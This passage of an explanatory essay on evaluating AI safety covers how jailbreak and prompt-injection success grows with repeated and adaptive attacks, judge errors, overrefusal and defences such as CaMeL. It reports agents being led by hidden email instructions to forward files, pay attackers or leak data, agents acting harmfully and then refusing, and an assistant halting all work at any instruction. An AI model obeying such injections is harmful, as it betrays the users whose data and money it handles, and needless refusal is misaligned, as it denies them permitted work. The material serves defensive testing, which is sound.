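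SABER assumes that attempts are independent, that the attack, the model and the judge stay the same throughout, and that a Beta curve fits. Every Beta curve implies that all requests eventually fail, so none can describe a system where some never do, such as the uneven email assistant. The tests covered jailbreaks of two fairly weak models, so a team that wants to apply SABER to hijacking should first check that it correctly predicts the results of, say, 200 attempts from 20.

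The ranking of two attacks can reverse with more attempts, because their success rates grow at different speeds. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly changes letters and capitals did worse on one attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial endings for requests. By 15 attempts, the random method was ahead. At 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, as scored by one of the two judges.

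Comparisons between systems can reverse in the same way, depending on how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose one release of the email assistant follows the Beta curve above, and another has α = 1 and β = 19, so that its weaknesses are spread more evenly. The second release has a lower attack success rate after one attempt (5% against 9%) and after ten (34% against 41%). Its rate becomes higher than the first release's at around 23 attempts, and after 100 it is 84% against 74%.

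### Repeated attacks on agents

The agent tests also show attack success rising with repeated attempts, though more slowly than if every scenario were equally vulnerable. CAISI repeated each of its five hijacking tasks 25 times on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Several later figures come from Anthropic's own reports on its models, and some of these use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. On an earlier version of that benchmark, a strong injection got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that injections had no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment, but succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts when the agent operated a computer screen. Anthropic's *System Card*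 (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for newer models on an updated version of the benchmark.

| Model and test | One attempt | After more attempts | If every scenario were equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
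| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, updated Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |

A Beta curve that fits the first two figures for Opus 4.5 would reach about 85% at 100 attempts, well above the measured 63%. Some scenarios were probably close to immune to the attacks in that test, a situation SABER handles badly.

Fable 5.1 did best on the updated benchmark. Its attack success rate was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15. These rates are based on five successes in about 7,100 runs. Most of the successes came from scenarios in which the agent operated a screen, where the rate was 4.1% after 15 attempts. In 23% of runs, a filter for cyber or biology content passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was about as resistant. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the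 most resistant, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

All the attacks in that benchmark came from earlier competitions, and Gray Swan picked 1,804 that had worked across many models. Nobody revised them for Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns that a model can resist known attacks and remain open to new ones, so a 1.0% rate after 15 attempts doesn't predict what 15 attempts by an attacker who studies the model would achieve.

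### Attackers who learn from failure

CAISI's other experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are adapted to the model. This version resisted previously known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of these attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI then held a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute, in which people tried to write attacks suited to this version. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

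The red team developed its attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and measured success on tasks it had held back. Otherwise, the 81% success rate could have come from attacks that happened to suit the tasks they were developed on. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments (banking, travel and a Slack workspace), so an attacker might succeed without knowing much about the system the model runs in.

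In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) compared repetition and adaptation in a controlled experiment. They built 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or judging a paper submission, and had language models attack one another. In each round, the attacking model wrote a text, the defending model replied, and a program checked the reply for a violation. The attacker kept a record of earlier rounds, but the defender started afresh each time. Each contest ended at the first successful attack or after 15 rounds, and counted as one trial.

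Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests.

| Defending model | Success in round one | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have given Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 perfect scores. The attack success rate was still rising at round 15, the limit the researchers set to reduce computing costs.

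To test whether extra attempts alone explained the rise, Jain and colleagues compared attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies with attackers that could not. Both had 15 attempts. The attackers with this record won 13 of 36 contests, while those without it won none of 36. The sample is small and covers only three scenarios, but chance would very rarely produce such a gap (*p* < 0.0001). SABER's projections would be of little use here because they assume that attempt 15 has the same chance of success as attempt 1.

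In another small test, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each round and 17 of 54 when it kept the conversation history. With new instructions written for a continuous conversation, attackers won only 8 of 54. An email assistant that handles each message in a new session puts every attacker in the first condition, which is the easiest for them.

A test with one attacker will also miss some successful attacks. For each defender, Jain and colleagues counted the distinct successful attacks that the three attacking models found. Together, the three found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best one alone, though they also ran three times as many contests. The agents in the study used no real tools and could only produce text, so the rates don't carry over to an assistant that can send email.

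### The 2026 competition

Human attackers adapted on a much larger scale in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026. Participants made roughly 272,000 attempts. They saw the agent's response to each one and could revise the attack before asking for a verdict.

The published success rates, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, divide successes by all attempts, so they are not ASR@*k*. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or about 320 per scenario on average. If each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 80% of scenarios would have had at least one success, so its weaknesses were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. The per-attempt rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants asked for verdicts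 on only 67,634 of their attempts, and dividing by that number would have raised the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a judge model scored the message. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about an important deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Dziemian and colleagues argue that concealment matters because most users read only the final message, not the log of the agent's actions.

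The second condition, concealment, lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment test. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried it out in 1% to 3% of attempts. For a team worried about stolen files, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant than the rate of concealed ones, because the file has been stolen whether or not the assistant mentions it.

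In other respects the competition favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation leading up to the injection and knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That description seems too strong, given the concealment rule and the many unskilled participants who lowered the average.

Afterwards the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One participant's set of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks exploit a general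 weakness in how models learn to follow instructions.

Jain and colleagues found less transfer, but in the same direction. They replayed 62 successful attack sequences three times on each model. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials on the original target and in 12% of trials on the other two models. Sequences that had first worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had first worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

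Transfer weakens any defence that depends on limiting attempts. An attacker can practise on one model for weeks and then send a single email to an assistant that runs on another. Attacks written for one model can also work on later ones. Anthropic tests its browser agents with attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and these still succeed against later models when the extra safeguards are off.

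### Defences under adaptive attack

Developers often support a new defence by showing that it blocks a published set of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences with attacks adapted to each one. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

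The automated attacks all follow the same loop. A program proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best candidates to propose better ones. Some attacks generate candidates by mathematical optimisation that uses the model's internal values, some train another model to write them, and some have a model mutate the most successful texts so far. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences by hand.

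The table gives results for some of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
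| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for matching actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks in the same test framework had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A developer who relied on those figures would have thought prompt injection was nearly solved.

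Part of the jump comes from repetition, because the automated search could try many candidates while a fixed attack got only one try. The attackers also had advantages that a stranger sending email would lack. Nasr and colleagues assumed plentiful computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. When they attacked filters, their program received the filter's confidence score after each try. Their results are therefore poor estimates of how often a typical attacker would succeed, but they do show that a determined attacker can get past these defences.

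On a subset of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants succeeded in all of them despite having limited feedback. The human figure counts a case as a success if anyone in the group succeeded, so it too is a best-of-many result. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install.

The defences and most of the models in that study are now old, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks remains. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers automated jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was. All three models resisted most attacks, and fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working.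 Most of the attacks that still succeeded adapted to the model's replies.

VentureBeat reports a prompt injection test of Opus 4.8 as a coding agent against Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack program. Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. Opus 4.6, an older model, had no failures in 200 attempts in a coding environment. The newer model may be weaker, but the attack program may also have improved, or the scenarios may have become harder, between the two tests. An adaptive test has no fixed difficulty, so a fair comparison of two releases requires running the same version of the attacker, with the same budget, against both.

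### How many attempts a real attacker gets

Anthropic calls its adaptive tests deliberately permissive. The attacker can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each, while real attackers usually don't know the system's details and risk detection with every attempt. How much these limits protect the email assistant depends on who is attacking it.

| Attacker | Attempts available | What the attacker sees | Most relevant figure |
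|---|---|---|---|
| A user trying to get past a refusal | Many, up to the usage limit | Every reply | ASR@*k* for an attacker who adapts |
| A stranger emailing one worker | Few before someone notices | Usually nothing, unless the attack works | ASR@*k* for fixed attacks and small *k* |
| A stranger with their own copy of the assistant | Unlimited in practice, then one or a few on the target | Everything during practice | One-attempt rate of attacks developed for this system, on tasks held back from practice |
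| A stranger emailing thousands of workers | One for each worker | Only the successes | One-attempt rate multiplied by the number of inboxes |

A stranger who emails an injection to one worker is at a disadvantage, because if the assistant ignores it and writes an ordinary summary, the attacker learns nothing about why it failed. The attackers without memory in Jain and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position and won no contests, even though they could try 15 times without arousing suspicion. But anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and practise on their own account, and CAISI's held-out tests suggest that what an attacker learns this way will often work on someone else's mailbox.

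Usage limits help less than they seem to. A limit of five refused attempts a day still allows 150 in a month, and under the Beta curve above, 150 attempts per request would succeed at least once on more than three quarters of the requests.

Detection can be more effective, because it can end the attack altogether. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed attempt has a probability *d* of getting the attacker blocked for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

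$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

With a 1% chance of success per attempt and no detection, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If the system catches one failed attempt in a hundred, the chance of eventual success falls to 50%, and if it catches one in ten, to about 9%. The formula applies only if a blocked attacker can't return under another name, which is a fair assumption for an employee using the company's assistant but not for a stranger who can open a new email account in a minute.

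Cost rarely stops an attacker who uses email. Anthropic gives the example of one message sent to a thousand inboxes, which compromises every agent that reads it and follows its instructions. At a success rate of 0.1%, the sender could expect to hijack one agent for almost no money, without emailing anyone twice.

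## What counts as a failure: refusals, partial answers and harmful actions

A success rate depends on how testers decide that an attack worked. For written answers, a judge reads each reply and labels it. For agents, a program can check whether a file left the mailbox or money left the account. The two methods produce different errors and sometimes give different results for the same run.

### Partial answers

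A tester who uses only the labels "refused" and "complied" has to count every hedged reply as one or the other, and that choice affects the results. Larsen's average flip rate fell by more than half when he merged partial compliance with refusal, and the same change would lower Heverin's escape rate for GPT-4o from 4.37% to 3.38%.

Partial answers also vary in how much they help the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks. SecureBio counts a reply as a refusal if the system blocks it, or if a jury of models finds that it doesn't substantively answer the question. As SecureBio has pointed out, the remaining replies can differ considerably in risk, so labelling them all "complied" hides that difference.

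A separate class for partial compliance needs a written rule, or two people will apply it differently. For requests that the email assistant write a threatening letter, the rule could be:

- full compliance: the user could send the letter as it stands;
- partial compliance: the reply contains threatening material, but the user would have to finish the letter;
- refusal: the reply contains no threatening material;
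- no usable reply: the reply is empty or incoherent, or a filter cut it off.

Apologies and warnings don't change the label. The table applies the rule to four replies.

| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| Declines, and offers to write a polite complaint | Refusal |
| Declines, then lists what the colleague would most fear losing | Partial compliance |
| Warns that threats can be illegal, then writes the letter | Full compliance |
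| Writes a stern letter that mentions "consequences" | Unclear until the rule covers hints |

Testers should decide how to count cases like the last one before they see any results, because afterwards they will know which choice makes the system look better.

A precise rule can still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule without error, and the results would still not measure safety.

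### When the judge is wrong

Even with a good rule, the judge will mislabel some replies. Let *r* be the true failure rate, *t* the share of real failures that the judge marks as failures (the true-positive rate), and *f* the share of safe replies that it wrongly marks as failures (the false-positive rate). The measured rate *m* is then

$$m = t\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

In an invented example, two systems each fail on 50% of requests, and the same judge scores them. System A places its harmful answers inside long, cautious replies, so the judge misses some of them. System B describes the danger in detail when it refuses, so the judge mistakes many of its refusals for harmful answers.

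| | True failure rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 82% | 10% | 41% + 5% = 46% |
| System B | 50% | 95% | 25% | 47.5% + 12.5% = 60% |

System B looks 14 points worse, although the two systems are equally safe. Running more requests would not remove the gap, because it comes from a consistent bias in the judge and not from chance.

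If the judge had the same error rates for both systems, the comparison would be distorted less. Subtracting one system's measured rate from the other's gives

$$m_A - m_B = (t-f)\,(r_A - r_B)$$

As long as *t* is larger than *f*, the safer system still scores better, but the measured gap between the two systems is smaller than the true gap. If *t* is 90% and *f* is 10%, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.

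False positives matter most when failures are rare, as they now are for the strongest models. Suppose a system fails on 1% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of safe replies. The measured failure rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the flagged replies are safe. If the developer eliminated every real failure, the measured rate would fall only to 5%.

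### Checking the judge by hand

To find out how inaccurate a judge is, people have to label some of the replies themselves. They should follow the same written rule, without knowing which system wrote a reply or how the judge labelled it. Two people should label each reply independently, because their disagreements often show that the rule is unclear.

A simple design samples separately from the replies that the judge flagged and the replies that it passed. If the readers find that a share *a* of the flagged replies are real failures, and that a share *b* of the passed replies are failures that the judge missed, the corrected failure rate is

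$$r = m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

For every 1,000 replies from System B, the judge flags 600, of which 475 are real failures, and passes 400, of which 25 are failures. So *a* is about 79%, *b* is about 6%, and the corrected failure rate is 50%. If the readers label 100 flagged and 100 passed replies, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.6 percentage points, small enough to show that most of the 14-point gap between the systems isn't real.

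The audit has to cover each system separately, since Systems A and B would need different corrections. Error rates can also differ between strata. A judge that does well on English letters may do badly on code or Chinese, so an error rate averaged over all strata will be wrong for each one, and wrong overall if the next test set has a different mix. Auditing 20 strata for two systems at 200 replies each means reading 8,000 replies, so most teams will have to focus on the strata that could change a decision.

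Missed failures are the hardest errors to find. If a system fails on 1% of requests and the judge misses half of those failures, a sample of 100 passed replies has about a 61% chance of containing none of the missed ones. A different judge can pick out passed replies that look suspicious. The readers should label those in addition to the random sample, because the formula holds only for a random sample.

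### Harmless requests from the wrong person

Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, an assumption that researchers increasingly question. Prompt injection is a strong reason to question it, because a refusal test doesn't measure whether an attacker can hijack the assistant, even when better labels make the test more accurate.

An email might contain a hidden instruction to forward the quarterly figures to an outside address. If the assistant's user had typed the same instruction, perhaps to send the figures to an accountant, the assistant should have followed it. The instruction is dangerous only because a stranger wrote it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain kinds of content, such as threats and malware. An instruction to forward a file includes no such content, so a model that refuses every request for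 such content may still carry it out.

Attackers can also divide a harmful act into harmless-looking steps. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test platform that simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal. In one attack, the attacker plants three notes in different places. One adds a change of emergency contact to the user's to-do list, another adds a deposit to be paid to the emergency contact, and the third contains an instruction for the agent to work through the list. Each note looks routine, but together they make the agent pay the attacker.

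The platform's results fit this argument. Agents were more vulnerable to attacks that depend on context, such as data theft and misuse of access rights, than to requests for sexual content or help with weapons. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the underlying models were trained to avoid harmful content.

The right response to most injections is to ignore them and finish the user's task, perhaps with a warning. OpenAI describes this behaviour in tests of dots, its always-on agents built on GPT-6 Astra. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 334 ordinary emails and 166 attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In the runs OpenAI inspected, the agents commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back risky actions and notified or consulted the user. Counting refusals of the user's request would have missed most of this behaviour.

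### Four kinds of assistant

Refusal robustness and injection resistance are separate properties, so an assistant can have either one without the other.

| Refusal robustness | Injection resistance | What the email assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Refuses to write a threatening letter however the user words the request, and ignores an emailed instruction to forward tax documents |
| High | Low | Refuses to write the letter, but forwards the documents |
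| Low | High | Writes the letter once the user calls it a speech for a play, but ignores the emailed instruction |
| Low | Low | Writes the letter and forwards the documents |

A refusal test gives the same score to the assistants in the first two rows, although only one of them is safe to connect to a mailbox.

Real models fall in different rows. When OpenAI ran a fixed set of difficult jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% to 59.0% of them across five categories. But it resisted 96.23% of attacks in OpenAI's indirect injection tests, which puts it roughly in the third row. The jailbreaks exaggerate this contrast because OpenAI had used attack programs to design them to work on earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra belongs in the first row, since it refused 91.5% to 98.3% of the jailbreaks and resisted 99.79% of the indirect injections.

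In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents built on Google's Gemini models came closest to the second row. They were less vulnerable when the attacker was the user than when it was a third party. Indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, which was the highest rate for any framework tested. An assistant built on a model with no safety training would belong in the last row.

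### Where refusal tests help

When the user is the attacker, a refusal is often the right outcome. An employee might ask the email assistant to write threats to a colleague or a phishing message to a customer. An injection test would not cover these requests because they involve no injected text. Chen and colleagues found that such misuse remains a serious problem for agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, carried out harmful requests from its own user in 59.6% of tests when running on the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

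Refusal training may also stop injections that ask for something plainly harmful. Two of CAISI's hijacking tasks involved phishing emails and a ransom demand, which a well-trained model might refuse to write no matter who asked. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, all seven models followed harmful near-target instructions less often than instructions that only made the result incorrect. Refusal training could explain this difference, though harmful changes may also be easier to notice. Chen and colleagues report that attacks succeeded less often in payment, shopping and travel services, where agents often ignored obvious injections. They attribute this to the sensitivity of those services.

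This protection is limited because the attacker chooses what to ask for. Someone who wants the company's files can ask the system to forward them without mentioning ransom.

### Scoring what the agent did

AgentDojo, the framework that CAISI used, scores actions instead of words. It runs user tasks paired with injected tasks, and each task has its own check, a short program that looks at the agent's output and at the state of the simulated mailbox, bank account or calendar when the agent has finished. AgentDojo then reports three measures:

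$$\text{usefulness without attack} = \frac{\text{user tasks completed}}{\text{user tasks attempted}}$$

$$\text{usefulness under attack} = \frac{\text{pairs with the user task completed and no harmful side effect}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{pairs with the injected task completed}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The two measures of usefulness show how an assistant achieved a low attack success rate (ASR). In the invented results below, each assistant attempts 100 user tasks without an attack, then repeats them with each of five injected tasks, making 500 pairs of user and injected tasks.

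| Assistant | Usefulness without attack | Usefulness under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows some injections | 80% | 70% | 5% |
| Stops work whenever an email contains an instruction | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores injections and carries on | 80% | 79% | 0.4% |

The second assistant has the lowest ASR of the three, but anyone could stop it from working by sending it an email. The first assistant also has failures that ASR doesn't count. In 25% of pairs, it neither completed the user's task safely nor did what the attacker wanted, compared with the 20% of tasks it failed without an attack.

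A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence. A weak model may try to steal five files and fail because it can't use the search tool. If the developer switches to a more capable model, the rate could rise even if the new model is no more likely to try to follow injections. Testers can find these cases in logs of attempted tool calls. They can also find runs in which the agent collected the files but never sent them, which is the agent's equivalent of partial compliance.

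Checking the final state catches failures that a judge reading the reply would miss. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out a harmful action and then refused. They think the likely cause is that these agents call several tools at once, without considering the consequences of each call separately. A judge that read only the final message would record these runs as passes.

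State checks detect only the outcomes that someone wrote a check for. A check on the mailbox, for example, misses a misleading summary, because the summary leaves the mailbox unchanged. Near-target attacks may alter one figure in an otherwise correct document, so the tester usually has to compare texts and often needs a model as judge. The judge-error formula then applies again. Testers must also decide whether an attack has to be hidden from the user to count as a success, as most scenarios in the 2026 competition required.

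### Excessive refusal

A system that refuses everything would pass any test that counts only harmful answers, so testers also need to measure how often it refuses legitimate requests. In SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models with their safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

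Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the traffic. If a service receives 1,000 harmless biology questions for every harmful one, then for each harmful question the newer model refuses about 37 more harmless ones and is 17 percentage points more likely to refuse the harmful one. The company may accept the extra refusals for questions about dangerous pathogens, but they would be hard to justify for questions about office mail.

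The result also depends on the test set. On its own broader test set, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. OpenAI warns that the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, on jailbreak tests may partly reflect a tendency to refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones.

Agents can also be too cautious about injections. Ordinary email is full of instructions, such as "reply by Friday" or "send the form to accounts", and sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow them, as in "do what Julie asks in her email". An assistant trained to distrust every instruction in its data would be useless for such work. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI release, 鲍 writes that the models sometimes mistook obstacles in their tests for prompt injections.

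A test set for the email assistant should therefore include legitimate emails that resemble attacks, such as a real request from the finance department to forward an invoice. The tester can then report both how often the assistant follows instructions it should ignore and how often it ignores instructions the user wanted it to follow.

### The two scores for GPT-6 Sol

OpenAI publishes separate scores for direct and indirect injection, and the difference between them is easy to underestimate. On October 7, 2026, it released an update on two of its models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on the direct tests and 97.13% on the indirect ones.

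Direct attacks succeeded in 0.01% of attempts (about 1 in 10,000), and indirect attacks succeeded in 2.87% (about 1 in 35).

OpenAI's direct tests use attacks from the user, and its indirect tests use attacks placed in third-party content. The indirect score is the share of attacks the model withstood, averaged over individual queries, so it describes single attempts and not what a persistent attacker would achieve. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly points out that the previous generation's scores do not give the probability of a breach in a real product.

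Neither score measures how often the model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI measures that with its fixed set of jailbreaks, on which the September version of GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% to 90.5% of requests, depending on the category. Calling the model "99.99% robust" would mean reporting only the highest of three quite different results. The indirect score is the most relevant for an agent that reads strangers' email.

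The model that OpenAI tested may also have seen similar attacks in training. OpenAI generates the test attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios copied from the 2026 competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. But a model trained against one attacker may resist that attacker better than it resists others.

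An outside test suggests that failure rates depend on the source of the attacks. GPT-6 Astra failed 0.21% of the time in OpenAI's own indirect prompt injection tests. If every attempt had that chance of success, the model would fail in about 3% of scenarios within 15 attempts. On Gray Swan's set of attacks from earlier competitions, it failed in 8.5%. Variation in difficulty between scenarios can't explain the gap, because for a given average failure rate it would make the 15-attempt figure lower. The attacks or the scenarios in Gray Swan's set must have been harder for the model.

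### Permissions and confirmations

A developer can reduce the harm from a hijacked assistant without changing the model's score on a refusal test. If the assistant's software cannot send attachments outside the company, an injected instruction to send one will fail even when the model obeys it.

Confirmations work in a similar way. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. It tested its models with and without that policy in simulated workplaces. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely.

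| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. It made much less difference to GPT-6 Astra, which was already careful. Astra leaked data about as often with the policy as without it. These tests mostly measure mistakes, so the policy could have a larger or smaller effect on deliberate attacks.

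This kind of policy is still text that the model has to follow. One of the attacks in DTap plants a forged email thread in which the user seems to approve the release of customer data. The agent reads the thread, takes it as consent and sends the data. A confirmation is much stronger if the software itself holds the message until the user presses a button, because an email can't press the button. But users who see the button 50 times a day may stop reading what they approve, so developers need to save it for actions that could do real damage.

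### Separating data from control

CaMeL, a design from 2025, goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one with access to tools and one without. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. If a user asks the email assistant to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to Julie, CaMeL takes these steps:

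1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program: fetch the notes, summarise them, send the result to Julie.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the notes in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. A quarantined model, which has no access to the assistant's tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data came from and whether the developer's security policy allows it to go to that recipient.

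If the notes contain an instruction to email a stranger, the quarantined model may obey it and write whatever the attacker wants. But the program has no step that emails a stranger, and nothing in the notes can add one, so the design prevents the email even if the quarantined model would fail every injection test.

CaMeL does not protect the content in the same way. An injection can still make the quarantined model put the wrong time or the wrong bank account number in the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this a data-flow attack, and the term covers many of the near-target attacks Gong and colleagues studied. Security policies can stop private data from going to the wrong person, but they cannot detect an inaccurate summary.

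The protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system in which one agent coordinated a database search agent and a messaging agent. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the database contained an injection. The coordinating agent put the summary, including the injection, into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

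Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for data. The privileged model in the receiving agent reads only the instructions. The researchers tested it with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo, using 949 injected cases for each model and setup.

| Set-up | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
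| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

In this test, nearly all of the improvement came from protecting each agent separately. The benchmark's attacks got through the gap between agents 0.2% of the time, but an attacker who knew about the gap could aim for it. Similarly, as EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) points out, the 0% attack success rate does not establish how the design would hold up against stronger attacks.

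Agents complete fewer tasks with the extra security. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the original CaMeL's reduction in completed tasks on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. They tested multi-CaMeL on a separate benchmark, AssetOpsBench, with 112 tasks. The agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks (between three and four) than with CaMeL in each agent separately. For the two strongest models, the difference was 0.85 points, about one task. EconoTimes notes that the confidence intervals for the two set-ups overlapped for every model, so some of the measured difference may be chance. The 3.2 points also exclude any reduction from using CaMeL in the first place.

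These experiments used no security policies, so they measure only the protection of the program's steps. Adding policies could prevent more data theft but could also block more legitimate tasks.

### EchoLeak

Refusal scores are of little use in assessing attacks like those made possible by EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. According to Cross, an attacker could send an email with hidden text, and Copilot would process it in the background and leak confidential data without the user clicking on or approving anything.

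A refusal test of the model behind Copilot would not have found this flaw. The user made no harmful request, and Copilot was meant to read mail. To catch the flaw, a tester would have had to plant text in an email, let Copilot process it, and check whether data had left the company. Checking only the sent-mail folder could have missed a leak by another route.

Copilot had all three features of Willison's lethal trifecta, and removing any one of them would have prevented the leak, whatever the model did with the hidden text. The software around a model can also create weaknesses. Cross cites two flaws that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. An injection could run unauthorised code because of how the framework turned the model's output into tool calls. Using a model that refused more requests would not have fixed either flaw.

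## How much a clean result proves

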